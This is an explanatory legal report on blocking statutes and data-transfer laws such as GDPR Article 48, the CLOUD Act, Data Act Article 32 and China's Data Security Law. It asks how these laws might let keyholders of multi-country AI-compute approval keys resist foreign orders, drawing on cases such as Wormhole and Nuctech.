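# Blocking statutes as legal grounds for keyholders to refuse foreign compulsion

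## What a blocking statute does and what a keyholder can be ordered to do

A blocking statute forbids people under a state's jurisdiction to comply with certain foreign orders or laws, or denies such orders any effect, often unless a domestic authority or a treaty permits otherwise. Governments have passed these laws since at least the 1960s, at first mainly to stop American courts and regulators from commanding businesses on their territory. Most of the disputes have concerned company papers and bank records. The laws may now have another use, because some designs for controlling powerful computers split the authority to run them among keyholders in several countries, any of whom may receive orders from a foreign government as well as from their own.

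A data centre could require three of five people to approve a large AI training run before it starts. Each of the five would be a keyholder, meaning a person or organisation that holds a cryptographic key, or a share of one, used to authorise the machines to act. The five may hold separate keys, or each may hold a key share, which is a piece of secret data that works only when combined with enough other shares. The rule that any three of the five are enough is called a threshold, written in general as k-of-n. If the five lived in five different countries, no government could start a run by pressuring only its own residents. The idea is still theoretical. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) describes training runs that begin only when all required parties sign, but found no prototype.

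### The orders a state can give

A state can order a keyholder to hand over the key share, use it, withhold it, or disclose records about it, such as a log of past approvals. The state that gives the order is the demanding state. The state whose blocking statute binds the keyholder is the home state.

In Britain, section 49 of the *Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000* lets officials with the right permission demand the key to "protected information", meaning data that nobody can readily read without the key, on grounds that include national security and preventing crime. Section 56 defines a key as data that gives access "with or without other keys", which looks wide enough to cover one share of a key split into five. But the power applies only to keys for data that the authorities already have or are likely to get, and it exempts any key that its holder intends only for making electronic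 signatures and has never used for anything else. A keyholder who approves a training run by signing a message would therefore probably fall outside section 49, while one whose share helps decrypt a stored AI model could well fall inside it.

A court can order someone to use a key without having power over the key itself. In February 2022 a thief took 120,000 units of the cryptocurrency ether, then worth about $325 million, from a service called Wormhole. A year later the High Court of England made an order against Oasis, a British company whose software the thief had used. Four of twelve keyholders could together change that software. According to Blockworks' *Wormhole Counter-exploit Forces Scrutiny of Multisigs in DeFi*, the group admitted an outside party, which rewrote the relevant contract and took the money back. The court got this result without anyone surrendering a key. The case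 comes close to forced approval, in which a state makes a keyholder use or hand over a key against the keyholder's judgement. It is an imperfect precedent because Blockworks does not report that any keyholder objected, and because the company and court were both British, so no second country's law stood in the way.

Forced refusal is the reverse, where a state forbids a keyholder to use a key that the keyholder would otherwise have used. Banks are familiar with such orders. When President Reagan froze Libyan property in 1986, the London branches of two American banks refused to release Libyan deposits. *Extraterritoriality in the 1990s* (Tereposky 1993), a paper for the Canadian government's investment agency, recounts that the depositor sued in England and won both cases. The English courts held that the law of the place where the bank kept the account governed the deposit, so the American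 order had no force there. No blocking statute was necessary. However, the banks had London branches that an English court could command, and a keyholder in a third country might be harder to release from a foreign prohibition.

### How a state reaches someone abroad

American courts must have personal jurisdiction, meaning authority over the particular person, before they can order discovery, the process by which each side in a lawsuit collects evidence. The Supreme Court has narrowed that authority, and Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Transnational Discovery* notes that lower courts now find it harder to get evidence from foreigners who are not parties to the case, even from foreign banks with American branches. American courts can still subpoena a US national or resident who is living abroad, so a keyholder's nationality matters as well as where they live.

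Courts usually put pressure on a foreign company through an asset or office in their own country. In the 1980s a grand jury in Florida wanted records from the Bank of Nova Scotia's branches in the Cayman Islands and the Turks and Caicos, where banking law forbade disclosure. The court served its demand on the bank's Miami branch and enforced it with a fine of $25,000 a day for contempt, which means disobeying a court. The Canadian government protested, and the fines came to $1,825,000.

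The threat of sanctions is sometimes enough to make a foreign bank disclose information, because a bank that wants to keep trading in New York has a lot to lose there. The US Securities and Exchange Commission suspected insider trading behind orders that Banca della Svizzera Italiana, a Swiss bank, had placed on an American exchange. The bank invoked Swiss secrecy law, but after the judge warned that sanctions would follow, it obtained waivers from its clients and disclosed the names.

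States also reach people through goods, ownership and travel. In 1982 the United States tried to stop foreign companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline out of Siberia. It claimed authority over re-exports of American goods, foreign products made with American technology, and foreign firms that Americans owned or controlled. It could claim the same authority over the machines in a data centre full of American-designed chips, whoever held the keys. The Helms-Burton Act of 1996, an American law against dealing in property that Cuba had confiscated, allows the United States to bar offenders from entering the country (Rotstein, 2019, *The Legacy of the Libertad Act*).

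A keyholder who receives a foreign order can obey it if the home state doesn't forbid it. A conflict of laws arises when the home state, which claims authority over everyone on its territory, forbids what the demanding state requires. Blocking statutes create that conflict on purpose. Tereposky says bluntly that they place private parties between contradictory commands so that a government can show it has an interest in the matter.

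### From antitrust to data

The dispute over foreign compulsion began with American antitrust law. In 1945 a US appeals court held, in a case against the Aluminum Company of America, that the main American antitrust statute applied to agreements made abroad if they were meant to restrain American trade and did so. Investigators and litigants then sought documents from foreign companies. The first wave of resistance was over shipping. In the early 1960s the US Federal Maritime Commission tried to regulate contracts between British exporters and shipowners, and Parliament responded in 1964 with an act that let ministers forbid compliance. West Germany, Sweden, Denmark, Norway, Finland and Belgium also passed shipping laws by the end of the decade.

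In the uranium litigation of the 1970s, Westinghouse Electric sued American and foreign uranium producers for fixing the world price. Foreign governments had set up the marketing arrangement at issue in response to an American embargo on foreign uranium, and they did not want an American court to examine it. Australia, Canada, France and the United Kingdom used existing laws or passed new ones to forbid disclosure. The American judge found "an irreconcilable conflict on precisely the same plane of national policy" and ordered disclosure anyway. According to Tereposky, the impasse then forced the parties to settle. The blocking orders did not excuse the defendants from disclosure, though they seem to have made the case much harder to bring to judgment.

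Britain replaced its shipping law with the much broader *Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980*. *Blocking Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* quotes the trade secretary as saying that the purpose was "to reassert and reinforce the defences of the United Kingdom". The Act lets British businesses sue to recover the part of an American damages award that goes beyond compensation. Canada followed with its *Foreign Extraterritorial Measures Act* (1985). When Congress passed Helms-Burton in 1996, Canada, the European Union and Mexico all legislated against it. American presidents suspended the right to sue under Helms-Burton until May 2019, which delayed the conflict with these laws by twenty-three years.

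More recent laws concern data. The European Union restricts transfers of personal data, and China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, and Data Security Law of 2021 may stop companies from sending evidence abroad. Blocking measures are also being used against sanctions again, as in a Chinese order of May 2026 that forbids compliance with American ones.

### Three designs

Most blocking provisions follow one of three designs, and a single act may contain several.

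The oldest form is a ban that a domestic ministry, regulator or court (the authorising body) can lift. Section 2 of the British Act lets a minister forbid a person in the United Kingdom to give a commercial document to a foreign court or authority, either absolutely or subject to conditions about consent. The ban applies only once the minister issues it. Switzerland and China instead have standing bans, under which the keyholder must obtain permission before complying. A keyholder under a standing ban can therefore refuse on the day the order arrives, while one in the United Kingdom would first have to persuade the government to issue a ban.

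Another kind of blocking statute denies effect to a foreign order unless a treaty supports it. Article 48 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation is the best-known example. The Canadian statute is stricter and bars courts in Canada from recognising or enforcing any Helms-Burton judgment, with no exception for treaties. Such a rule protects the keyholder's property at home. But it does not by itself make obeying the foreign order an offence, so it gives the keyholder a weaker ground for refusing when the demanding state threatens property elsewhere.

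The last design forbids people to obey foreign measures named in the law or in an order made under it. The EU's Regulation 2271/96 does so for certain American sanctions. China's Ministry of Commerce issued its first such order on 2 May 2026, concerning American sanctions on five refineries, according to Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that companies may apply for an exemption. This design is the natural response to forced refusal, because sanctions are mostly orders not to deal with someone.

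### What a foreign court makes of the conflict

The demanding state's court decides how much weight to give another state's prohibition. Most of the reported decisions are American. Courts there treat the question as one of comity, the discretionary respect a court gives to another state's laws and interests. They consider how important the evidence is, how specific the request is, whether the information originated in the United States, whether the requesting party can get it some other way, and which country's interests would suffer more. These factors come from an older restatement of American law, and the Supreme Court endorsed them in *Aérospatiale* (1987).

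A person caught between two states' laws may also plead foreign sovereign compulsion, the defence that another state's law left no choice. Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Foreign State Compulsion* explains that no general rule of international law obliges a court to accept it. American courts generally require a severe penalty abroad, a real likelihood that the foreign state will impose it, and a good-faith effort to avoid the conflict. In *Rogers* (1958), a Swiss company that had tried hard to comply escaped dismissal of its claim, but the Supreme Court left the trial judge free to infer that the missing documents were unfavourable. The Court also held that the documents remained in the company's "control" despite the Swiss prohibition, and a keyholder could expect a court to treat a key share the same way. In *Linde* (2013), a bank's defence failed because it had disclosed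 similar records before without being prosecuted. In *Richmark* (1992), a Chinese company's defence failed partly because it never asked its government for permission to disclose.

Rotstein writes that defences based on blocking statutes "almost uniformly fail" in US courts. Yeung (2023), in *Do PRC Blocking Statutes Excuse Chinese Entities from US Discovery Obligations?*, reports that Chinese defendants have consistently lost and finds little evidence that China enforces its bans. Tereposky reached a similar view of blocking orders thirty years earlier. These assessments concern people whom a US court could already reach, mostly in disputes over documents. A keyholder with no property, employer or travel plans in the demanding state would seldom appear in such cases, and being outside the court's reach may protect that keyholder more than the statute does.

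Instead of ordering a keyholder directly, a government can use a mutual legal assistance treaty (MLAT) to ask the keyholder's home state to obtain evidence through its own authorities. The Hague Evidence Convention of 1970 provides a similar procedure for civil and commercial lawsuits, and courts can also send each other formal requests called letters rogatory. The home state's officials handle these requests and may refuse them. But *Aérospatiale* made the Convention optional for American courts, which rarely require its use between the parties to a case. These channels also exist mainly to obtain evidence, and a keyholder's approval of a training run isn't evidence.

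### Questions for each law and each dispute

How much a blocking statute is worth to a keyholder depends on the answers to five questions:

1. Does it forbid only disclosure, or any act of compliance?
2. Who can lift the ban?
3. What is the penalty for obeying the foreign order, and has anyone ever had to pay it?
4. What did the demanding state do when it met the law?
5. Would the law cover a key share, or an order to use a key?

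The last is the hardest, because legislators had paper records in mind. Under the British Act, a "document" includes any device used to record or store material, so a hardware token holding a key share might qualify if it relates to a business. An order to use the share is not a demand for a document, so the minister would have to rely on section 1. That section covers any kind of foreign requirement or prohibition, but only if it arises from measures that regulate international trade and threaten British trading interests, and only if it applies to people who carry on business in the United Kingdom. Section 1 would probably not help a professor who held a share as a public service.

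The Canadian statute is broader. Section 5 allows the attorney general, with the foreign minister's agreement, to forbid any person in Canada to comply with a foreign measure that affects international trade and infringes Canadian sovereignty. The word "measure" covers judgments, directives and "intimations of policy". An individual who disobeys risks five years in prison, and Canada can try the offence even if it took place abroad. If a court believes that someone may ignore a ban on disclosing records, it can have the records seized and held while the ban lasts. If a key share counts as a record, a Canadian court could use this power to place it with a custodian of its choosing, beyond the demanding state's reach.

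## GDPR Article 48 and the US CLOUD Act

The Canadian ban binds nobody until the attorney general issues an order. Article 48 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, needs no such step. It applies whenever a court or authority outside the EU orders a company inside it to hand over personal data. European governments worry most about American orders, because Congress passed the CLOUD Act in 2018 to reach data that technology companies store abroad.

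### What Article 48 provides

Article 48 covers "any judgment of a court or tribunal" and any decision of an administrative authority from outside the EU. In its *Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 GDPR* (2025), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection regulators, explains that this includes any official demand, whatever the foreign body calls it. The demand can come from a tax office or a banking regulator as well as from the police.

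The demand must require "a controller or processor to transfer or disclose personal data". A controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles it on the controller's behalf, as a cloud company does for its customers. Personal data means information relating to an identifiable living person. The EDPB takes "transfer or disclose" to include any way of making the data accessible to a foreign authority.

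Under Article 48, a demand of this kind is "recognised or enforceable in any manner" only if it is based on an international agreement, such as an MLAT, between the requesting country and the EU or a member state. A French court could not, for example, seize a company's assets in Lyon to enforce a disclosure order based on American law alone. The EDPB observes that this reflects the ordinary rule of international law that a court's judgment has no effect abroad unless an agreement gives it one. So even without Article 48, a foreign court could have expected little more enforcement in the EU.

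Article 48 ends "without prejudice to other grounds for transfer pursuant to this Chapter". That chapter, Chapter V, governs all transfers of personal data out of the EU. A company may therefore lawfully obey an American order that is unenforceable in the EU if the transfer satisfies another rule in the chapter.

### The two tests for a company that wants to comply

The GDPR forbids many disclosures to foreign authorities, but the prohibition comes from its general rules on using and exporting data. The final guidelines of June 2025 show how those rules apply. For example, a payroll company in Dublin might receive a letter from a financial regulator in New York asking for the salary records of a client's staff.

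The payroll company is a processor, so it has to promptly tell its client about the letter from New York, unless EU or national law forbids that, and should follow the client's instructions. The client then needs a legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR for the disclosure and a separate ground under Chapter V for sending the data out of the EU, and the letter provides neither.

The most straightforward legal basis is a legal obligation, which exists if an international agreement lets foreign authorities make requests directly to private companies. The EDPB knew of few such agreements, and its one example, a protocol to the Convention on Cybercrime, had not yet come into force. If the only agreement is an ordinary MLAT, the company should generally refer the foreign authority to the authorities in the company's own country.

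Without an agreement, the client needs another legal basis for disclosure, and the EDPB interprets these narrowly. Consent will usually be inappropriate, and the performance of a contract cannot be used at all. A task in the public interest must have a basis in EU or national law. The vital interests of the person concerned might justify disclosure in a case of child abduction. The client can rely on its own legitimate interests only in exceptional circumstances, after weighing them against the rights of the people in the records. A company under threat will mostly want to avoid punishment abroad, but the EDPB concluded in an earlier opinion on the CLOUD Act that individuals' rights would override that interest.

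Besides a legal basis, the client needs a ground for the transfer. The European Commission may have issued an adequacy decision, a finding that another country protects personal data well enough, but the client has to check that the decision covers this transfer. An international agreement may provide safeguards, including enforceable rights for the people concerned and limits on passing the data on. If neither applies, the client may be able to rely on one of the few exceptions, or derogations, in Article 49, such as important reasons of public interest or the defence of legal claims. The EDPB reads these narrowly and considers them suitable mainly for occasional transfers. The exception for legal claims could still help a company defending itself in an American lawsuit.

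No ministry has to approve the company's decision. A company that is unsure whether an international agreement exists may consult its government, but it makes the decision itself and is accountable for it afterwards.

Under the guidelines, Article 48 does not apply in the common situation where an American authority orders an American parent company to produce data and the parent asks its Irish subsidiary for it, because the order went to a company in the authority's own country. The subsidiary must still pass both tests before it sends the data. But a parent that can open the files from its own offices may not need to ask the subsidiary.

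A company that breaches the GDPR's rules on transfers, including Article 48, risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Regulators do impose large fines for transfers. Ireland's regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion in 2023, but under Article 46, and for Facebook's routine transfers to the United States rather than its response to a particular American order. No company seems to have been fined for breaching Article 48 itself, possibly because a company that discloses too readily also breaches the general rules, which are easier for a regulator to rely on. Regulators may also never hear of foreign demands, which are often confidential. The lack of fines makes Article 48 a weaker defence in American courts, which look for a real likelihood of punishment before they excuse anyone from an order.

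### The reach of the CLOUD Act

The CLOUD Act grew out of a dispute over warrants, described in the Congressional Research Service's *Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the CLOUD Act*. American judges could already order technology companies to disclose the contents of customers' messages if there was probable cause to believe the messages contained evidence of a crime. Microsoft argued that such a warrant did not cover emails it stored in Ireland. Congress settled the question by statute shortly before the Supreme Court was due to decide it.

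The CLOUD Act's main provision, *Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records* (GovInfo), applies to companies that offer electronic communications or remote computing. They must disclose customers' communications and records within their "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is inside or outside the United States. Georgetown Law points out that the Act does not define that phrase. American courts have interpreted "control" broadly before, as with the Swiss company's documents in *Rogers*.

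The Act gives a provider one special way to object on grounds of comity, which PolicyRisk summarises in *Title 18, §2703*. Within 14 days, the provider can ask the court to modify or block the order because it conflicts with foreign law. This route is available only if the foreign government has a qualifying agreement with the United States, so a provider relying on the GDPR can use it only if the EU or the member state has such an agreement. The court weighs much the same factors as in an ordinary comity case, plus the penalties the provider might face and the user's and the provider's ties to each country. Meanwhile, the provider must preserve the data but need not produce it unless the court finds that it is needed immediately.

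A provider without that route can still make the ordinary comity argument under the older case law, which the Act leaves unchanged (Justia reproduces the clause). Courts have mostly rejected that argument when it rested on a blocking statute.

The CLOUD Act is also not the only US law that exposes American providers. In *Proposition de loi relative à la sécurisation des marchés publics numériques*, the French senator Olivia Richard (2025) contrasts it with section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets American authorities collect foreigners' data from American cloud providers without a warrant.

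The CLOUD Act applies to providers of communications or remote computing services, so it does not cover an engineer in Tallinn who keeps a key share on a hardware token. If she backs up the share with an American cloud company, US authorities can serve an order on the company without involving her. Whether that gets them the share depends on whether the company can read the backup.

### Microsoft's testimony and the American response

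On 10 June 2025, a French Senate inquiry into public procurement heard two witnesses from Microsoft France. The Sénat's *Convocation* (2025) lists them as Anton Carniaux, director of public and legal affairs, and Pierre Lagarde, technical director for the public sector. The inquiry asked Carniaux whether he could guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without explicit French authorisation. According to PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access*, he conceded that he could not. ActuIA's *Sensitive data and Cloud Act* quotes the company's position as "If we are compelled, we provide the data".

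Corine de Bilbao, the president of Microsoft France, gave more reassuring testimony to an inquiry of the lower house in May 2026, also under oath. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026) records her as saying that Microsoft routinely contests requests for customers' data, does not give the authorities its customers' encryption keys, and has never disclosed a French public-sector customer's data to a foreign authority. Her account and Carniaux's can both be true, because a company can challenge every order it receives and still obey the ones it fails to overturn.

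Outsiders have trouble checking how often that happens. At the same hearing, a Google representative said that US rules let the company publish the number of intelligence requests only in broad ranges, such as 0 to 500. An Amazon representative argued that a company can hand over only data it can technically access. For a keyholder, this lack of access is probably the more dependable protection, since it doesn't require the cloud company to win in court.

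On 23 November 2026, US Secretary of State Marco Rubio sent diplomats a cable, which Reuters obtained, telling them to defend the CLOUD Act to foreign officials by 19 December. The News International's *US CLOUD Act sparks global concerns as Rubio directs diplomats to defend* (2026) reports that they were to argue that American law provides safeguards, including judicial review, that many other countries have similar rules, and that nobody should equate the Act with China's data laws, which the cable describes as lacking due process and rights of appeal. Rubio objected in particular to SecNumCloud, a French security certification for cloud services designed to escape foreign law, and to a proposed EU Cloud and AI Development Act. He warned that such measures could shut American companies out of public contracts.

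The cable shows that a state demanding data can press the company or person holding it, and can also press their home state to weaken the law that protects them. A keyholder has no say in how the home state responds.

The Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act on 3 June 2026, and the Council of the EU, where the member states' governments negotiate, aims for adoption in the last quarter of 2027. According to EconoTimes (2026), the Act would set EU-wide criteria for the sovereignty of cloud services and give public authorities ways to buy from less dependent providers. But according to a Council progress report, it is also meant to keep most of the market open to like-minded partners. Unlike Article 48, the proposal aims to reduce the number of companies in Europe that a foreign state can command, so that less depends on how those companies respond to an order. But it works largely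 through public purchasing, so it might do nothing for keyholders at a privately owned data centre.

### Why a key share usually falls outside Article 48

Article 48 protects personal data, and a key share is normally a long random number that contains no information about anyone. A foreign order to hand over a key share would therefore not usually fall under the article, even if the share is stored in an envelope with the keyholder's name on it.

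However, records about the keyholders, such as a log of who approved which training run and when, contain personal data. If an American court ordered a European data centre to disclose that log, the centre could invoke Article 48 and would have to apply both of the EDPB's tests before complying.

The EDPB applies Article 48 to every way of making personal data accessible, so surrendering the only key to an encrypted medical database would probably count as disclosing the records, at least if the foreign authority already had the encrypted copy. The argument is weaker when the key is split into shares. If decryption requires three shares, one share alone reveals nothing, and the authority might have to collect the other two from people in other countries before it could read anyone's data.

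An order to use a key share to start a training run is even further from what Article 48 covers, because the keyholder would be approving an action without disclosing anyone's records. Article 48 also wouldn't help a keyholder who is ordered to refuse approval, since that involves no disclosure either.

### Article 32 of the EU Data Act

The EU has a parallel rule for non-personal data. Article 32 of its Data Act, a regulation of December 2023 published on EUR-Lex, applies to "providers of data processing services", which broadly means cloud companies, and to non-personal data held in the EU. Like Article 48, it denies effect to a foreign disclosure order unless an international agreement supports the order. It then goes further and sets conditions for complying without one. If compliance would risk breaking EU or national law, the provider may give access only where:

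1. the foreign legal system requires such orders to be specific and to set out their reasons and proportionality;
2. a court there can review the provider's reasoned objection;
3. that court has the power to take account of interests that EU or national law protects.

Even then, the provider may hand over only the minimum the request allows. It must also tell the customer beforehand, unless secrecy is necessary for law enforcement.

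An American warrant would arguably meet these conditions, because a judge issues it on probable cause, the provider can object, and the court can consider comity. Rubio told his diplomats to emphasise similar safeguards. If his description of Chinese law is right, a Chinese order would not meet the conditions, and Article 32 would be a bigger obstacle to China than to the United States. It is less clear whether collection under section 702 would meet the conditions, because it requires no individual warrant.

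Suppose the engineer in Tallinn has backed up her key share with a cloud company in Frankfurt, and an American court orders the company to produce it. The share is non-personal data held in the EU by a cloud provider, so Article 32 probably covers it. The order would have no force in a German court. But as the regulation is worded, the three conditions apply only if disclosure would risk breaking another EU or national law, and it isn't obvious which law that would be. Trade secrets law is one possibility. A government that wanted to protect keyholders could remove the doubt by passing a law against disclosing key shares.

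Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, seems to take a stricter view. Its *International governmental access to data* advises that without a treaty, a provider may share data only if the foreign legal system has adequate safeguards and sharing would not conflict with EU or national law. On that reading, the Frankfurt company would have to examine the foreign safeguards even if it found no conflicting law.

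Article 32 does not protect the engineer if she keeps her only copy of the share on a token in a desk drawer, because she is not a cloud provider. The law therefore gives less protection to what may well be the safer way to store a share. Article 32 also would not cover an order from the foreign court to use the share, because it concerns orders to "transfer or give access to" data, and approving a training run does neither. An order to withhold approval falls outside it for the same reason.

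The data centre is better placed than its keyholders to rely on Article 32. If it sells computing to customers, it is probably a provider itself, and a foreign order to give access to an AI model stored on its machines would be the kind of demand the article addresses. Article 32 also requires providers to take "all adequate technical, organisational and legal measures" to prevent unlawful foreign access. A provider could argue that splitting the decryption key among people in several countries is one such measure. The Data Act might therefore encourage the use of keyholders while doing little to protect them. Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the Data Act* (2025) sets out amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025, which may change the details.

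As under the GDPR, the company decides first whether it may comply, without needing a ministry's permission. It may ask the competent national authority whether the foreign legal system meets the three conditions, but the Bundesnetzagentur does not regard the answer as binding. If the authority says that the conditions are not met, or does not reply within a month, the company may refuse the foreign request on that ground. Being able to refuse without a reply helps a provider that wants to resist.

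If the provider thinks the order may affect the national security or defence interests of the EU or a member state, it must ask the authority for an opinion, which the Bundesnetzagentur treats as binding. A foreign attempt to obtain a powerful AI model or its keys would very likely raise such concerns, and the government would then decide.

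## China's Data Security Law Article 36 and the EU's demand for Nuctech's emails

The EU limits what companies in Europe may give to foreign authorities, but its own investigators also demand data from abroad. In April 2024 the European Commission asked two subsidiaries of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, for employees' emails stored on servers in China. China's Data Security Law forbids people in China from giving such data to foreign investigators without official approval. In the dispute that followed, the EU was the demanding state and China the home state.

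### A standing ban on disclosure

Article 36 of the law, in force since September 2021, has two parts. The first, in DigiChina's English translation, *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), has China's "competent authorities" handle requests from foreign courts and law enforcement bodies, under treaties or on the basis of equality and reciprocity. The second forbids organisations and individuals in China to give those bodies any data stored in the mainland, however trivial, without the authorities' approval.

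Under Article 48 of the same law, a company that discloses without approval risks a fine of 100,000 to 1 million yuan, and the managers and staff directly responsible risk 10,000 to 100,000 yuan each. If the consequences are serious, the company must pay 1 million to 5 million yuan (up to roughly €600,000), individuals may have to pay up to 500,000 yuan, and the authorities can suspend the business or revoke its licences. Article 48 sets no prison term, but anyone who discloses state secrets without approval can be imprisoned for up to seven years under a separate secrecy law.

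Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law applies the same ban to personal information. According to Prighter's *Rules for Cross-border Provision of Personal Information*, it binds any "personal information processor" and again requires the competent authority's approval. This rule would cover a log of keyholders' approvals, but not a key share.

Little is known about how to get approval. Article 36 doesn't name the authorities, prescribe a form or set a deadline, and it gives hardly any guidance on how they should decide. Article 6 divides the supervision of data among the regulators of sectors such as finance, telecommunications and education, and gives separate duties to the police and security services. A keyholder at a bank might therefore have to ask a different body from a keyholder at a university. The EU Data Act allows a provider to refuse if the authority hasn't replied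 within a month, whereas Article 36 requires a keyholder to refuse for as long as it has no reply.

The ban does not keep the data from the Chinese government. Article 35 obliges organisations and individuals to cooperate when the police or the national security authorities need data to protect national security or investigate crime. Those authorities must first go through "strict approval procedures", but the data holder has no part in them. A company that refuses to cooperate risks a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan, which is lower than the fine for obeying a foreign court, though a keyholder living in China would probably worry about other consequences too.

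### The inspections and the first court order

The European Commission was acting under the Foreign Subsidies Regulation, a 2022 EU law against non-EU government support that distorts competition in the EU. Its inspectors visited Nuctech's offices in Poland and the Netherlands from 23 to 26 April 2024. The Commission's *Summary notice concerning the initiation of an in-depth investigation in case FS.100068* traces control of the company through a state nuclear corporation to the Chinese government, so Nuctech would be asking its ultimate owner for any approval to disclose.

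The inspectors asked for the contents of several employees' mailboxes. The subsidiaries replied that these employees were Chinese citizens whose emails were on the parent company's servers in China. According to China Daily (2026), Nuctech refused access, citing the Data Security Law among other rules. On 8 May the Commission told the subsidiaries that its requests stood. It also wanted a legal hold on the mailboxes, so that nobody could delete or alter their contents. On 29 May the subsidiaries challenged the inspection in the EU's General Court and asked the court's president to suspend the inspection and the data requests until judgment. The inspection resumed in Brussels the next day, since a lawsuit does not by itself suspend a Commission decision.

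Nuctech faced much larger potential fines from the EU than from China. Wolters Kluwer's *Scanning for Foreign Subsidies* puts the maximum fine for hindering an inspection at 1% of the previous year's turnover, with further penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay. For a company with annual sales of €500 million, the maximums would be €5 million and about €68,000 a day. The daily penalties alone would exceed the highest fine under Article 48 of the Data Security Law after about nine days.

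To obtain a suspension, the subsidiaries had to show that they had an arguable case, that waiting for judgment would cause them serious and irreparable harm, and that their interests outweighed the Commission's. On 12 August 2024, the president of the EU General Court ruled against them on all three points in *Nuctech Warsaw Company Limited and Nuctech Netherlands v Commission* (2024).

He did not accept that the emails were out of the subsidiaries' reach. The subsidiaries had argued that their parent had to answer requests for data held in China, and the parent believed that it had to take account of Chinese law. But they had not explained why they could not open the mailboxes themselves, for instance from laptops connected to the Chinese servers, or how Chinese law could prevent companies established in Europe from responding. The second point is a problem for anyone relying on Article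 36, because its ban is addressed to "domestic" organisations and individuals.

The president also observed that every Chinese provision the subsidiaries cited forbade disclosure only without prior authorisation, and that they had not shown that they had sought any. Their argument about prison failed because they had not shown that the mailboxes contained state secrets or, if they did, that the Chinese authorities had refused permission to disclose them. The other penalties were mostly fines, and the president held that purely financial harm is not normally irreparable, because a company can recover the money later.

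The subsidiaries might have lost even with better evidence, because the president held that the validity of the Commission's decision depended on EU law, not Chinese law. Companies that choose to do business in the EU cannot, in principle, use another state's rules to resist EU law. They may store their emails where they like, but they cannot use that choice to deny the Commission access, he reasoned, because companies would then have an incentive to move their data abroad to frustrate investigations.

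A&O Shearman's *EU Foreign Subsidy Regulation* concludes that companies in this position may need to ask the Chinese authorities for an exemption or risk punishment in both China and the EU. Asking leaves the decision to the Chinese government. If it consents, the company no longer has an excuse for refusing the EU's demand. If it says no, the company can at least prove that the conflict is real, though on the president's reasoning an EU court may still order disclosure. American judges have been no more receptive to China's data laws.

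### The appeal and the hearing

Nuctech appealed and told The Standard that it was also cooperating with the Commission (*China's Nuctech launches new appeal against EU inspection of company*). The Vice-President of the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, dismissed the appeal on 21 March 2025. According to Simmons & Simmons' *FSR and Nuctech* (2026), the Vice-President treated Chinese fines as essentially financial harm and found the risk of suspended operations, lost licences or prosecution either unsupported by concrete evidence or too uncertain. By this stage, Hirst and Crofts reported in *Nuctech sees EU top court reject interim block on subsidy raid* (2025), the company was trying to stop investigators from using evidence they had already collected. The Commission resumed its inspection in Brussels two weeks after the dismissal and opened an in-depth investigation that December.

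The General Court heard the main case on 14 April 2026. VBB's *EU Foreign Subsidies Regulation (FSR)* (2026), by the law firm that represents Nuctech's subsidiaries, says the dispute concerns 21 mailboxes that Nuctech had archived in China before it had any reason to expect an investigation. The Regulation lets inspectors demand information "accessible to the entity subject to the inspection". The court must decide whether the archived mailboxes fit that description and whether the demand was compatible with international law. Crofts's *Nuctech's IT choices in focus as EU judges weigh demands* (2026) reports that Nuctech accused the Commission of interfering with companies' freedom to organise their own computer systems, and that the Commission's lawyers replied that businesses active in the European market must follow its rules.

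MLex's *EU court questions Nuctech's 'accessibility' of Chinese information in FSR raid* reports that Nuctech also told the judges that EU officials had forced it to hand over digital information "under duress", although doing so risked breaking the Data Security Law. China does not seem to have punished anyone for the disclosure. The parent company had first judged that Chinese law barred it. Article 36 gave Nuctech a reason to resist, but it had to do so without a public ruling on the mailboxes from any Chinese authority, and it eventually gave in to pressure from the Commission.

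The court had not ruled by mid-June 2026 and does not appear to have ruled since. Simmons & Simmons expect the outcome to affect the Commission's powers of remote investigation under other EU laws, possibly including its AI law. If the court interprets "accessible" broadly, the ruling could strengthen the Commission's position against any company in Europe whose staff can log in to a system elsewhere, such as a signing service for approving training runs.

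### How Decree 835 works

The day before the hearing, China published a decree that lets its government intervene directly in such disputes. Xinhua's *China issues rules on countermeasures against foreign states' unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2026) reported that the 20-article decree from the State Council, China's cabinet, was published on 13 April with immediate effect, though several law firms date it 7 April. The decree, usually known by its number, 835, targets foreign measures that violate international law and harm China's sovereignty, security or development interests, or the rights of its citizens and organisations.

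The first step is identification, in which the Ministry of Justice investigates a foreign measure together with other ministries. According to CMS's *State Council Decree 835*, it considers whether the measure breaks international law, whether the conduct has a sufficient connection with the foreign state, whether the measure harms Chinese interests, and any other factor it thinks relevant. These criteria give the ministry wide discretion. A company can suggest that the ministry examine a particular measure but cannot make the determination itself.

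If the ministry finds the measure unlawful, it may announce this publicly. CTILS's *Legislative Restraint and Administrative Buffering* (2026), a commentary by two lawyers at Global Law Office, stresses the word "may", because the government can decide that an announcement would do more harm than good. Once the ministry makes an announcement, no organisation or individual may carry out the measure or help carry it out. The ban is not limited to Chinese nationals or to companies in China.

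In "special circumstances", the decree lets someone who needs to comply with the foreign measure apply to the ministry for consent, explaining the facts, their reasons and how far they need to comply. CMS found no public example of such an application, so it is unclear what would count as special or how long a decision would take. CTILS advises a company to first assess whether obeying the announcement would cause it catastrophic harm, and to consider applying if so.

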